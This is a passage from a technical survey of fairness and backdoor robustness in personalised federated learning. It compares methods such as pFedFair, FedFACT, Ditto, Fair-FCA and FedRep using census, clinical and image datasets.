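$$\text{global}=\text{unique}+\text{redundant},\qquad \text{local}=\text{unique}+\text{masked}.$$

Unique disparity is information about a person's group that the decision reveals but the client doesn't. Redundant disparity is information about the group that either one reveals, and masked disparity is information that appears only when the decision and the client are considered together. Hamman and Dutta illustrate each kind with an example of two lenders in which only that kind is present.

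| Kind | Example | Global disparity | Local disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Both clients have equal numbers of men and women and approve only men | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant | One client's applicants are 90% men and it approves everyone; the other's are 90% women and it rejects everyone | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Masked | Both clients have equal numbers of men and women; one approves only men, the other only women | 0 | 1 bit |

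The two banks with approval rates of 60% and 20% are a milder version of the redundant case. Their global disparity is about 0.04 bits, so a small number of bits can correspond to a large gap in approval rates.

Removing all local disparity therefore also removes global disparity if and only if no redundant disparity is left. Spreading the groups evenly over the clients is enough to ensure this. A globally fair system, in turn, is unfair at some client as long as any masked disparity remains. Hamman and Dutta note that these results still hold when each client adapts the global model, because the personalised models can be treated as a single model that takes the client as an extra input. Personalisation therefore can't avoid the conflict between local and global fairness.

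They also pose an optimisation problem that finds the highest accuracy any method could reach within given limits on both disparities. Suppose again that 60% of the first bank's applicants and 20% of the second's would repay, whatever their sex. Perfect predictions are locally fair, but closing the global gap means getting at least 24 of the 200 decisions wrong, for instance by approving 24 more women who won't repay, so accuracy is at most 88%. The banks then treat men and women differently. To satisfy both standards, the two banks must approve the same share of applicants, which means at least 40 wrong decisions and limits accuracy to 80%. With other data, meeting the local standard lowers accuracy more. On the Adult census dataset, split so that the link between sex and income differed between clients, most of the disparity was masked, though some was redundant.

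These limits are optimistic because they allow for a model that is always right. Duan and colleagues calculate a more realistic limit. They train an ordinary federated model, estimate the detection rates its scores can achieve for each group at each client, and use a linear program to find the most accurate combination that meets the fairness constraints. In one of their tests, federated averaging was right 84.8% of the time, with gaps between groups of 28.7 points locally and 21.5 globally. Their adjustment reduced the gaps to 1.9 and 1.5 points and accuracy to 81.3%.

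### The same constraint, different models

*pFedFair* (2025) gives a further reason to combine constraints with personalisation. It shows that clients with different demographics may need different models to satisfy the same constraint, even if the same input has the same right answer for every client.

Suppose now that the two banks differ only in how many men and women apply. At both of them, 60% of the men and 20% of the women would repay, and the inputs reveal who. Without a constraint, one perfect model serves both banks and approves 60% of men and 20% of women. Demographic parity within each bank requires a single approval rate $r$ for both sexes. If a share $p$ of a bank's applicants are men, the smallest possible share of wrong decisions is

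$$p\,(0.6-r)+(1-p)\,(r-0.2)\quad\text{for } r \text{ between } 0.2 \text{ and } 0.6.$$

The error rate is lowest at $r=0.6$ when most applicants are men and at $r=0.2$ when most are women. The first bank should therefore approve 60% of each sex and the second 20%, and each then gets 8% of its decisions wrong. A single model that satisfies the constraint must use the same rate at both banks, and its average error is 20% at any rate between 20% and 60%. In this example, personalising the constrained model removes three fifths of the errors.

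pFedFair divides the work between two kinds of model. The clients train a global model for accuracy alone, much as in federated averaging, so it can learn from everyone's data. Each client also has a personalised model, which draws on the global one and balances accuracy against the gap between groups in that client's own data. The fairness requirement thus applies to the personalised models, and a client with mostly male applicants doesn't impose its compromise on a client with mostly female ones.

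*pFedFair* compares its method with three alternatives that use the same type of fairness penalty: local-only training, federated averaging and pFedMe. In one set-up, some clients had 2,000 men and 400 women, and others had the reverse. The paper reports that its method balanced accuracy and fairness better than a shared model trained with the penalty. In runs with 20 and 50 clients, local-only models sometimes had a smaller fairness gap but were much less accurate, and a small gap alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that rejects everyone has no gap.

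The method aims only at local demographic parity. In the bank example, its ideal outcome is 60% approval at one bank and 20% at the other, the rates in the table of approvals above. The global gap would still be 24 points, down from 40 under the unconstrained model. Equal opportunity would also suffer. Of the second bank's 20 male applicants, 12 would repay but only four would get a loan, while every creditworthy woman would get one.

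### Limiting both gaps at once

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FedFACT*, set one limit on the global gap and a separate limit on the gap at each client, and look for the most accurate set of personalised models within all of them. FedFACT attaches a price to each limit. When a client's model approves too few women, the price of breaking its limit rises, and wrongly rejecting a woman costs more in training. Each round works as follows:

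1. Every client combines the shared model with a local model of its own, giving more weight to whichever has had the lower loss.
2. It counts the combined model's right and wrong decisions for each demographic group.
3. It adjusts the price for its own limit and calculates its contribution to the price for the global limit.
4. It trains both models with the new costs and sends the server the change in the shared one, together with its contribution to the global price.
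5. The server averages the changes to the shared model, updates the global price and sends both back.

A second version uses similar multipliers to correct a trained model's scores without changing the model, so the clients and the server need to exchange only the global multiplier.

The table shows results on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who has a high income. Zhang and colleagues divided the data among five clients so that the relation between sex and income varied from client to client. The gaps are demographic parity gaps in percentage points, and the local gap is that of the worst client.

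| Method | Accuracy (%) | Global gap | Local gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 85.3 | 16.0 | 23.6 |
| Duan and colleagues' adjustment | 81.0 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| FedFACT in training, global limit only | 82.1 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| FedFACT in training, local limits only | 81.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| FedFACT in training, both | 81.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| FedFACT after training, both | 81.3 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

With only a global limit, FedFACT nearly closed the global gap but left one client with a gap of almost ten points. Adding local limits fixed that but lowered accuracy by another point. One would expect this result if much of the disparity in these data is masked. Masking is a harder explanation to apply to the version that works after training, because it reached nearly the same gaps on Adult whichever limits Zhang and colleagues imposed.

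Zhang and colleagues had set every limit to one point, but the local gaps on test data were still above two. On Compas, a dataset about criminal reoffending, the local gap was 6.8 points for the version that works after training and 7.9 for the other. They attribute this to limited data, since a model can meet a limit on its training records but exceed it on new people. The comparison is also weak evidence about personalisation itself, because the competing methods differ from FedFACT in many other ways. pFedFair's comparison with a constrained shared model is more relevant.

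### No group worse off

A constraint on the gap can be met by making the better-served group's predictions worse. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a different standard, which they call fair use. They study models personalised to demographic groups rather than to federated clients, with characteristics such as age and sex as inputs. Let $R_s(h)$ be the error rate for group $s$ under model $h$, let $h_0$ be a generic model trained without those characteristics, and let $h_s$ be the personalised model as it treats group $s$. Fair use requires

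$$R_s(h_s)\le R_s(h_0)\quad\text{and}\quad R_s(h_s)\le R_s(h_{s'})\ \text{ for every other group } s'.$$

No group must do worse than it would with the generic model, and no group must be able to do better by claiming to be another group. Anyone can check this by training one extra model.

Personalisation can reduce error on average while increasing it for some groups. In a screening model for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex reduced the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These two groups make up 15% of the 1,152 patients.

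A model that is too simple can cause this. Suppose young men and old women have a disease, while young women and old men don't. A model that adds one fixed amount to the risk for being young and another for being female will give young women the highest risk. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' example of 101 people, the best model of this type makes 24 errors, compared with 50 for the generic model. All 24 are made on young women, for whom the generic model makes no errors.

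On four of six clinical datasets, logistic regression with the group characteristics added as simple inputs produced a statistically significant violation in error rate for at least one group. Training a separate model for every group, the equivalent of separating cohorts completely, removed all violations on one heart dataset, but on another dataset it raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%.

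In a case study of 2,066 patients with kidney injury, a model that used race and sex to predict death had an overall error rate 1.4 percentage points lower than a generic model's, but its error rate was 2.7 points higher for Black men and 1.9 points higher for men in the category "other". Giving those two groups the generic model's predictions would undo the harm without affecting anyone else. For Black men, a model trained only on their data had an error rate 15.6 points lower than the generic model's. The test set had only about 410 patients in six groups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

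The same comparison is possible in federated learning, with the global model as $h_0$ and each client's personalised model checked group by group. In the bank example, it would reveal a weakness. If both banks shared a constrained model with an approval rate of 40%, eight of the 12 creditworthy men at the second bank would get loans. With its own constrained model, the bank makes far fewer errors overall, but only four of those men get loans. The personalised constraint suits the local majority but here leaves the local minority worse off. Demographic parity holds in both cases, so measuring the gap in approval rates wouldn't reveal the change.

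Fair use doesn't limit the difference in error rates between groups. If personalisation lowers men's error rate by ten points and women's by one, it meets the first condition, although the difference between them may have grown. Fair use therefore can't replace a limit on that difference where the law or the operator requires equal treatment. Checking fair use also requires enough data from each group. With an error rate of 20% and 100 people in a group, the standard error of the measured rate is four points, which is larger than most of the changes in the sleep apnoea example.

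### What a constraint costs and needs

The main objection to constraints is that they reduce accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the most varied clients, FedFACT with both limits, applied after training, was 1.5 to 4.7 points less accurate than federated averaging on the four datasets. Loosening the limits recovered little of this. With a more random division of Adult, raising both limits from zero to four points increased accuracy only from 82.7% to 82.8%, against 84.5% for federated averaging. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because these tests measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are prejudiced, some of the lost accuracy was agreement with the prejudice.

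Papadaki and colleagues object to forced equality for a different reason, which is that methods aiming for no difference between groups degrade the model for the groups it serves well. They prefer to minimise the worst-served group's loss and to make the model worse for another group only where that is unavoidable. This approach leaves a gap in place if closing it would help nobody.

Constraints also require someone to know who belongs to which group, but in federated learning the server sees neither the data nor the sensitive attributes. Salazar and colleagues describe two ways round this. Clients can measure fairness on their own data and report summary statistics, or they can contribute records to a validation set at the server, which gives up some privacy. *FedPF* (2025) has each client store sensitive attributes separately from the other data, and is designed to balance fairness and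 accuracy against privacy. Duan and colleagues found that the fairness gaps grew as privacy protection became stricter. FedFACT needs the attributes during training, and the version that adjusts scores after training also needs them for every new decision, so a bank using it would have to ask each applicant's sex or race before deciding. Attackers can also target the constraints. According to *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients can manipulate fairness measures during their local updates to make the global model less fair.

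Even a client that records the attributes may have too few people from some group to measure a gap. Papadaki and colleagues compared two ways of protecting the worst-served group. One gave each group a single weight across all clients, and the other gave each group a separate weight at each client. With 40 clients that each had a little data from every group, the worst group's loss on Fashion MNIST was 0.307 with common weights and 0.346 with separate ones. With ten clients, and so more data at each, the difference nearly vanished (0.310 against 0.316). A bank with no female customers on record can't apply a local constraint, and has to rely on other banks to learn how its model would treat women.

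## Does a cohort's bias come from other cohorts or from its own data?

A bank that trains a shared model with other banks may pick up their bias against women. Training a separate model should narrow the fairness gap if the gap comes from the other banks. If it comes from the bank's own records, training separately will preserve it and may remove the data that would have corrected it. Ding and colleagues were considering only bias from other participants when they suggested that separate models might be fairer. Experiments on census and hospital records have since found both kinds of bias, sometimes in the same federation.

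### Census data from 51 clients

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, used US census data with 51 clients, one for each of the 50 states and one for Puerto Rico. Each client had 1,000 people's records for training and 2,000 for testing. Chang and Shokri trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job, or has public health insurance. For each task, they compared local-only training, federated averaging and centralised training, which pools all the records. Centralised training isn't an option when clients can't share data, but including it helps to distinguish the effect of other clients' data from the effect of averaging models.

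The table gives the equalised-odds gap in percentage points, measured on each client's own population and averaged over the clients.

| Task and groups | Local-only | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 14.6 | 17.7 | 19.8 |
| Income, by race | 50.6 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Employment, by sex | 9.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Employment, by race | 37.4 | 24.3 | 23.7 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
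| Health insurance, by race | 22.6 | 17.0 | 16.1 |

Joining the federation widened the gap between men and women on the income task by a little over a third, and narrowed the gap between races on the employment task by about as much. The change in the race gap on the income task is smaller than the variation between training runs. All the race gaps are large partly because they compare the best- and worst-treated of nine groups, some of which have very few members in many states. Federated models were more accurate than local-only ones on all three tasks, for example 78.5% against 73.8% on income.

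Chang and Shokri emphasise that federated learning can make models less fair than local-only or centralised training would. On these census tasks, this happened only for income. For employment and health insurance, the federated gaps were smaller than the local-only ones and no larger than the centralised ones. For income, 3.1 points of the 5.2-point increase in the gap between the sexes also appear under centralised training, so they come from the pooled data rather than the averaging. This split is rough because the centralised gap varied by about three points between runs.

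However, averaging can widen a gap even when no cohort is unusual. Chang and Shokri also divided CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, at random among clients, so that the clients' data differed only by chance, and trained models to predict whether the person is young. The gap between the sexes was 21.9 points with local-only training, 22.2 with centralised training and 26.4 with federated averaging. On the income task, four other federated algorithms gave nearly the same gap between the sexes as federated averaging, between 19.9 and 20.3 points. A fifth, Scaffold, halved the gap to 9.9 points, but its accuracy of 69.5% was below that of local-only training.

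### How bias travels between clients

The income model received each person's sex as an input. Each unit $j$ in its first layer computes

$$h_j=\max\Big(0,\;u_j s+\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j\Big),$$

where $s$ encodes the person's sex and the $x_i$ are the other inputs. If every $u_j$ is zero, the model can't use sex directly. The larger these parameters are, the more the prediction changes when the same person's sex changes from male to female. In the income model, 104 of the 1,792 parameters act directly on sex.

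Chang and Shokri measure a client's own bias by the fairness gap of a model trained only on that client's data. Training the shared model on a heavily biased client's data enlarges the parameters that act on sex. The server then averages the clients' models, so every client starts the next round with slightly larger values for these parameters. A client with little bias shrinks them in local training, but the next average partly restores them. Local training narrowed the fairness gap for the least biased client and widened it for the most biased one, while averaging had the opposite effect on each.

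To test whether these parameters control the gap, Chang and Shokri multiplied them by 0.1 in the finished federated model. The gap fell from 19.8 points to 5.0, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 96 points and cut accuracy to 67%. Rescaling the other parameters in the first layer hardly affected the gap. This is strong evidence about where the model stores its bias, but weaker evidence about where the bias came from, because local-only models also rely on sex. At the most biased client, the local-only model relied on sex more than the federated model did.

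A separate calculation addresses the origin. In every round $t$, Chang and Shokri recomputed the average without client $i$ and measured how the gap changed on client $j$'s data. Summed over all rounds, the influence of $i$ on $j$ is

$$I_{i,j}=\sum_t\big[\Delta(w_t^{-i};D_j)-\Delta(w_t;D_j)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the fairness gap, $w_t$ the shared model, $w_t^{-i}$ the average without client $i$, and $D_j$ the data of client $j$. A positive value means that client $i$ made the model fairer for client $j$. Clients with small gaps of their own tended to have a positive influence on others, and clients with large gaps a negative one, which grew throughout training. This is the best evidence in the paper that bias travels. It removes a client from one round at a time, though, and a model trained without that client from the start might differ by more or less than the sum suggests.

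The mechanism is also easiest to see when sex is an input. A lender that leaves out race may still have postcodes, which can closely predict race. Clients could then still pass on bias through the parameters that act on postcodes, but shrinking those parameters would also discard legitimate information about where people live. Chang and Shokri leave this case to future work.

### What a client imports and what it gives up

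On income by sex, the gap widened in most states after they joined the federation. States with large local-only gaps tended to gain from joining, while those with small ones tended to lose. Chang and Shokri report strong correlations between a state's own bias and its gain, but some of this correlation comes from how gain is defined. It is the local-only gap minus the federated gap, so a large local-only gap raises both quantities. Even if the two gaps were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would be about 0.71. Chance also contributes, since a state whose local-only gap was large by chance will seem to benefit from joining. The influence calculation doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

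Separating clients' models can increase bias for some clients and reduce it for others, as a small example shows. Suppose ten clients share a single parameter that measures how much the model relies on sex. With squared losses of equal steepness, the ideal value is 1 for two biased clients and 0 for the other eight, so the shared value is 0.2. With $\lambda=1$, Ditto puts each client halfway between its own ideal value and the shared one, which is 0.6 for the biased clients and 0.1 for the others.

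| Training | Two biased clients | Eight other clients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only (λ = 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Ditto, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Shared model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Moving from the shared model to Ditto halves the bias that the eight clients pick up from the two biased ones, but it also halves the correction that the two biased clients receive, from 0.8 to 0.4. Both effects are proportional to $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the weight that Ditto puts on the shared value, so a single penalty weight $\lambda$ can't block the bias and keep the correction. Changing $\lambda$ redistributes the bias among clients but leaves the average at 0.2.

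Letting the penalty weight differ between clients would do better. The other eight clients could use $\lambda=0$ and still contribute to the shared model, while the two biased clients adopt that model almost unchanged. The average would drop to 0.04. But the eight would lose everything else they could learn from the federation, which raised accuracy by almost five points on the income task.

They would also need to know that they are among the eight. Suppose a state has 2,000 test records, including 500 high-income men and 300 high-income women, and its model detects about half of each group. The standard error of the measured difference in detection rates is then about 3.7 points. The average harm from joining was 5.2 points, so many states couldn't tell from their own test data whether joining helped or harmed them.

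Separate models do even worse compared with sharing when clients' biases point in opposite directions. Suppose one client has an ideal value of 1, another has $-1$, and the remaining eight have 0. The shared value is 0, so the federation removes both biases. Sharing can never increase the average size of the bias in this simple model, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. But the average income gap grew in the census experiment, so if neural networks behave roughly like this model, bias passed between clients can't fully explain the increase.

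### A test in intensive care

Chang and Shokri propose personalisation as a possible remedy, on the grounds that a client need not overwrite its whole local model with the global one. They didn't test it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare*, did so with Ditto. (This is the hospital study that Salazar and colleagues summarise, so the mixed results reported earlier aren't additional evidence.)

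At 24 or 48 hours into an intensive care stay, the models predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. The eICU dataset came from 42 hospitals across the United States. The MIMIC-IV dataset came from a single medical centre, and Wang and colleagues divided it artificially among 20 clients. The table shows equalised-odds gaps in percentage points for the 24-hour predictions. The age groups are patients over 63 and everyone else.

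| Data and groups | Local-only | Federated averaging | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, by race | 69.4 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| eICU, by sex | 18.9 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| eICU, by age | 26.7 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| MIMIC-IV, by race | 54.7 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| MIMIC-IV, by sex | 11.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, by age | 13.5 | 10.9 | 12.0 |

Across the 24-hour and 48-hour predictions, Ditto had a smaller gap than local-only training in 11 of 12 comparisons, but a larger gap than federated averaging in 10 of 12. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant 24-hour differences between Ditto and federated averaging. Personalisation also added little accuracy here. On eICU, the 24-hour AUROC was 0.779 for local-only training, 0.817 for federated averaging and 0.820 for Ditto.

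Ditto's gaps mostly lie between those of the local-only and global models, as the example with ten clients would predict. Wang and colleagues also explain this by saying that a personalised model interpolates between the local and global ones, and so inherits some of the local model's bias. At the most biased hospital, the local-only model relied heavily on race. The personalised and global models relied on it less and had learned much the same patterns. Ditto therefore kept most of the global model's reduction in bias at that hospital, but only by staying close to the global model.

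Hospitals differ widely around these averages. The gains at more biased hospitals and losses at less biased ones, mentioned earlier, are relative to local-only training. Wang and colleagues show them only for eICU, and some of the correlation again comes from how the comparison is made. Compared with the global model, Ditto gave most hospitals a similar gap, but made some fairer and others less fair.

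The small number of deaths at each hospital makes it hard to tell the hospitals apart. Wang and colleagues included only hospitals with more than 100 deaths, and set aside 15% of each hospital's data for testing. A hospital just above the threshold would have had about 15 deaths in its test data, spread over several racial groups. If a group had two of those deaths and the model had a 50% chance of detecting each one, the group's measured detection rate would be 0% or 100% half of the time. Averaging over 42 hospitals reduces this noise, so the drop from 69 points to 27 is probably real, but an individual hospital's ranking depends a good deal on chance.

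Chang and Shokri's own medical test is even less conclusive. They trained on skin images from four centres. At all four, the accuracy gap between men and women was larger with federated averaging than with local-only training. But the federated model was less accurate at every centre, by 6 to 18 points, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. The shared model had trained badly, so the larger gap is weak evidence that bias came from other centres.

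Personalisation can also be where the problem begins in language models. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that local fine-tuning can adapt a model to how most users write their prompts. Combining the results can then widen performance gaps between clients, and the server may not notice because it sees neither the clients' data nor their models' outputs. These gaps are between clients rather than demographic groups.

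### Narrower gaps without a fairness goal

Personalisation doesn't always force a choice between imported and local bias. In their census experiments, Yang and colleagues found examples of a benefit from more varied data and, separately, of accuracy gains that also narrowed the demographic parity gap.

Predicting employment with race as the protected attribute shows what the paper calls the statistical advantage. In most states, employed people who were not White made up about 10% of the records, while employed White people made up about 35%. A state training alone has too few examples of the smaller group to predict employment well for its members. Every collaborative method had a smaller gap than local-only training. Clustering and FedProx, a method that penalises distance from the global model, did slightly worse than federated averaging because both restrict how much clients learn from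 each other. Fine-tuning did better than federated averaging because it starts from a model trained on all clients' data.

When sex is the protected attribute, the same task shows a computational advantage. Men and women had similar data and appeared in similar numbers, so training that made the model more accurate also tended to make it treat the two groups more alike. All the personalised methods were more accurate and fairer than federated averaging, which was fairer than local-only training.

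The results differed for income by sex, where every collaborative method was more accurate but less fair than local-only training. Personalised models were slightly fairer than the federated one. The ranking agrees with Chang and Shokri's result on the same task, but Yang and colleagues explain it differently. They say that pursuing accuracy doesn't narrow the gap in predictions because the share of high earners differs between men and women.

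A rough calculation suggests that lower accuracy alone could account for about three fifths of the difference in equalised-odds gap between the federated and local-only models in Chang and Shokri's experiment. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the federated model's decisions is replaced with coin flips, its accuracy $a$ becomes $(1-\varepsilon)a+\varepsilon/2$ and its gap is multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$. Lowering accuracy from 78.5% to the local-only figure of 73.8% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 16.5%, which narrows the gap from 19.8 points to 16.5, compared with 14.6 for local-only training. Real local-only models don't flip coins, so this only indicates the approximate size of the effect. Still, if a state left the federation to narrow its gap, much of the improvement might come from its new model making more mistakes about everyone.

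### When separate thresholds are fairer

Yang and colleagues also prove that clustering can narrow fairness gaps under certain conditions. In their model, each person has a single score, and a client approves everyone above a threshold. Clients fall into two clusters with different best thresholds, and the best shared threshold lies between them. The overall gap is the average of the two clusters' gaps, weighted by each cluster's share of clients, so it measures local rather than global group fairness.

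In one of their simulations, qualified people in cluster A score 7 on average in the advantaged group and 6 in the disadvantaged group, while unqualified people score 4 and 3. Scores in cluster B are three points higher. Every distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The best thresholds are 5 for cluster A and 8 for cluster B. Suppose the server averages these thresholds, weighting each by its cluster's number of clients. The table gives the gap in approval rates between qualified members of the two groups, in percentage points.

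| Thresholds | Gap in A | Gap in B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate (5 and 8) | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Shared, two thirds of clients in A (6) | 34.1 | 0.1 | 22.8 |
| Shared, half in A (6.5) | 38.3 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Shared, one third in A (7) | 34.1 | 2.1 | 12.8 |

The shared threshold is too high for cluster A, where it rejects many qualified people, especially in the disadvantaged group. In cluster B it is so low that nearly all qualified people in both groups are approved. Separate thresholds therefore narrow the gap between groups in cluster A but widen it in cluster B, so the average gap falls only if cluster A is large enough.

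Proposition 1 in the paper generalises this for equal opportunity, the measure in the table. It assumes that every distribution has a single peak, that the disadvantaged group's peaks are no higher than the advantaged group's, that cluster A has the lower threshold, and that at least half of each group in cluster A is qualified. Under these assumptions, separate thresholds give an average gap no larger than a shared threshold does when cluster A's share of clients is above a certain level. The formula allows that level to be 100%, in which case there is no second cluster and the result is empty. A lemma in the proof shows that cluster B's own model is never fairer for it than the shared one, so clustering can help on average and still make the model less fair for some clients.

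The result depends heavily on the fairness measure. At a shared threshold of 7, cluster B approves 50% of unqualified people in the advantaged group and 16% in the disadvantaged group, a gap of 34 points, compared with 14 under its own threshold. On equalised odds, which also counts mistaken approvals, the shared threshold makes both clusters less fair.

Proposition 2 covers demographic parity in cluster A only. It assumes normal distributions with equal variance, again with at least half of each group qualified, and adds a condition on how many people score near the threshold. Raising a threshold rejects the people just above the old one, so the gap in approval rates grows if they make up a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the advantaged one. In the simulations, the gap grows when qualified and unqualified people have clearly different scores. With a standard deviation of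 1 and two thirds of clients in cluster A, moving to the shared threshold raises that cluster's gap from 13.6 to 18.1 points. With a standard deviation of 2, the gap falls from 15.0 to 14.2.

Neither proposition applies when most people in both groups are unqualified. In one such simulation, the average equal-opportunity gap was 15.6 points with separate thresholds and 13.3 with a shared one. Most people in the income data are in the lower-income class, so the propositions probably don't explain why personalised models were slightly fairer than the federated one on that task. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the federated model may have fitted the lower-income majority too closely.

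### Keeping the correction while limiting the import

If a client can gain from some partners and lose from others, it could choose partners by how fairly their models treat its own population. Yang and colleagues build this into the clustering method IFCA. In their version, Fair-FCA, client $i$ joins the cluster

$$c(i)=\arg\min_k\;\gamma F_i(w_k)+(1-\gamma)\Psi_i(w_k),$$

where $F_i$ is the loss of cluster model $w_k$ on the client's data and $\Psi_i$ is its fairness gap there. With $\gamma=1$ this is IFCA, and with $\gamma=0$ only fairness counts. The clients still train for accuracy alone once they have chosen.

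The best partners for fairness may have different data. In a simulation with eight clients, clients 1 and 3 were grouped together under $\gamma=1$ because their scores differed from everyone else's. Under $\gamma=0$, which considers fairness alone, they joined the four other clients whose two demographic groups had identical score distributions, and the remaining two formed their own cluster. On census and simulated data, choosing by fairness alone gave gaps comparable to, and sometimes smaller than, those of two methods that explicitly correct unfairness. But the improvement over IFCA can be small. In one comparison on employment by race, the equal-opportunity gap fell from 7.8 to 7.0 points and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.5%. On income by sex, the gap fell by only 0.1 points.

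Fair-FCA considers how well a cluster's model serves a client, but not how the client would affect the cluster. A heavily biased client may join a cluster because its model is fair, and then make that model less fair for the others. A second method, Fair-FL+HC, accounts for effects in both directions by testing each client's model on the other's data and using the larger of the two fairness gaps when deciding whether to group them. This protects clients with little bias, but it also tends to exclude the biased clients that most need correction. Another weakness is that all clients train a shared model before clustering begins. In simulations where groups or outcomes were unevenly represented, Fair-FCA was fairer, which Yang and colleagues attribute to bias spreading during this shared training.

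The server can give biased clients less weight instead of excluding them. In *Fairis*, it weights client $k$ in proportion to $\eta-\mathcal{F}_k$, where $\mathcal{F}_k$ is the client's equal-opportunity gap on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\eta$ is slightly above 1. With $\eta=1.01$ and three clients whose gaps are 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the first gets 9% of the weight instead of a third. That client has less influence over the others but still receives the shared model, which can correct its own bias. If all three had a gap of 0.5, their weights would stay equal and the method would have no effect. *Fairis* reports that it does not contain bias when the honest clients are already unfair, and that no weighting rule was best on ordinary uneven data. Its guarantees also assume that clients report their gaps honestly, which is a serious weakness because a client can pick up bias that someone planted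 on purpose. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* reports that one malicious client can increase bias by up to 90%.

Clients can also correct their own data before they share anything. Chang and Shokri tested an existing method that gives each combination of group $s$ and outcome $y$ a weight in training. The standard weight is

$$\frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)},$$

which removes the statistical link between group and outcome. Suppose a state has equal numbers of men and women, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women have high incomes. High-earning women then get a weight of 1.5 and high-earning men 0.75, with smaller adjustments for the rest, so that the weighted share of high earners is 30% in both groups.

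When every state reweighted its data for sex, the federated model's income gap fell from 19.8 points to 4.5, with an accuracy of 78.1%. Local-only training had a gap of 14.6 points and an accuracy of 73.8%. Reweighting was therefore both fairer and more accurate than leaving the federation, and it left the biased states with little bias to pass on. *Fairis* warns that averaging can undo such local corrections when clients' data differ, but it didn't on this task. Chang and Shokri didn't combine reweighting with personalised models. *pFedFair* comes close by penalising unfairness in each client's personalised model.

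Reweighting for sex improved predictions for women but worsened them for men. It also left the income gap between races at 52.1 points, and reweighting for race instead reduced that gap only to 36.7. Many states had a small gap on one of these attributes and a large gap on the other, so they might not agree on which to correct.

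## Which attacks does personalisation stop?

With Ditto, an honest client can rely less on the shared model if it does badly on the client's data. The client can't detect a backdoor this way, because the model stays accurate on inputs without the attacker's trigger, and honest clients have no inputs with the trigger to test it on.

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, ran 600 experiments to test whether personalisation protects clients from backdoor attacks. They tried four attacks on six methods, using FEMNIST with 200 writers and CIFAR-10 with 100 simulated clients. Fine-tuning, Ditto, pFedMe and FedEM use full sharing, while FedBN and FedRep use partial sharing. In FedEM, each client mixes several shared models in its own proportions. A single hostile client took part in every tenth round and could alter only its own data. An attack's success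 rate is the proportion of inputs containing the trigger to which honest clients' models assign the attacker's label.

Sharing the full model gave little or no protection. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly large image network, the strongest attack, Blended, succeeded 97.5% of the time against federated averaging and 95.6% against Ditto. pFedMe did better when clients trained for three passes per round, but the attack success rate rose by 15% when they trained for six. FedRep kept Blended's success rate below 20% and those of the other three attacks below 10%. FedBN kept all four below 20% on ResNet-18.

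A rate below 10% is about what one would see without a backdoor, since every model makes some mistakes. *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports later CIFAR-10 tests in which unattacked models gave the attacker's label to between 6.5% and 11.5% of inputs with the trigger. In Qin and colleagues' tests, robust aggregation did worse than FedRep. Krum, strict clipping and added noise weakened the Blended attack but reduced accuracy a lot, while multi-Krum kept the accuracy but didn't stop the attack.

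### Why a private classifier helps

FedRep's shared layers learn the trigger. When Qin and colleagues plotted the features from these layers, most images with the trigger fell into a single cluster. The protection comes from the classifier, or head, which each client trains on its own clean data and never shares.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let $z$ be an input's features and $a_c$ the classifier's weights for class $c$, so that the score for that class is $a_c\cdot z$. A training step on an example with label $y$ changes the weights by

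$$a_c\leftarrow a_c-\eta\,(p_c-\mathbf 1[y=c])\,z,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. The change is always a multiple of $z$. Suppose the trigger adds a vector $t$ to the features, and clean images have no features in that direction. Training on clean images then never changes $a_c\cdot t$, which is the amount the trigger adds to the score for class $c$. In FedRep, this amount stays near its small random starting value for every class. In a shared classifier, the attacker has already made it large for one class, and fine-tuning on clean data leaves it large.

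Fine-tuning did fail in the experiments. Even after 50 passes over a client's data, the Blended attack's success rate on the small network hadn't changed. Qin and colleagues suggest that clients have too few clean examples, and that a backdoor is harder to remove when few training images carry the trigger (0.55% here). But the calculation suggests that more clean examples of the same kind wouldn't help much.

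Simple-Tuning, the proposed remedy, resets the classifier to random values after training, then retrains it on the client's own data while keeping the other layers fixed. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 for models trained with federated averaging. The BadNet attack uses a small patch in the corner of the image as its trigger.

| Network and attack | Before | Classifier retrained without a reset | Simple-Tuning |
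|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Blended | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
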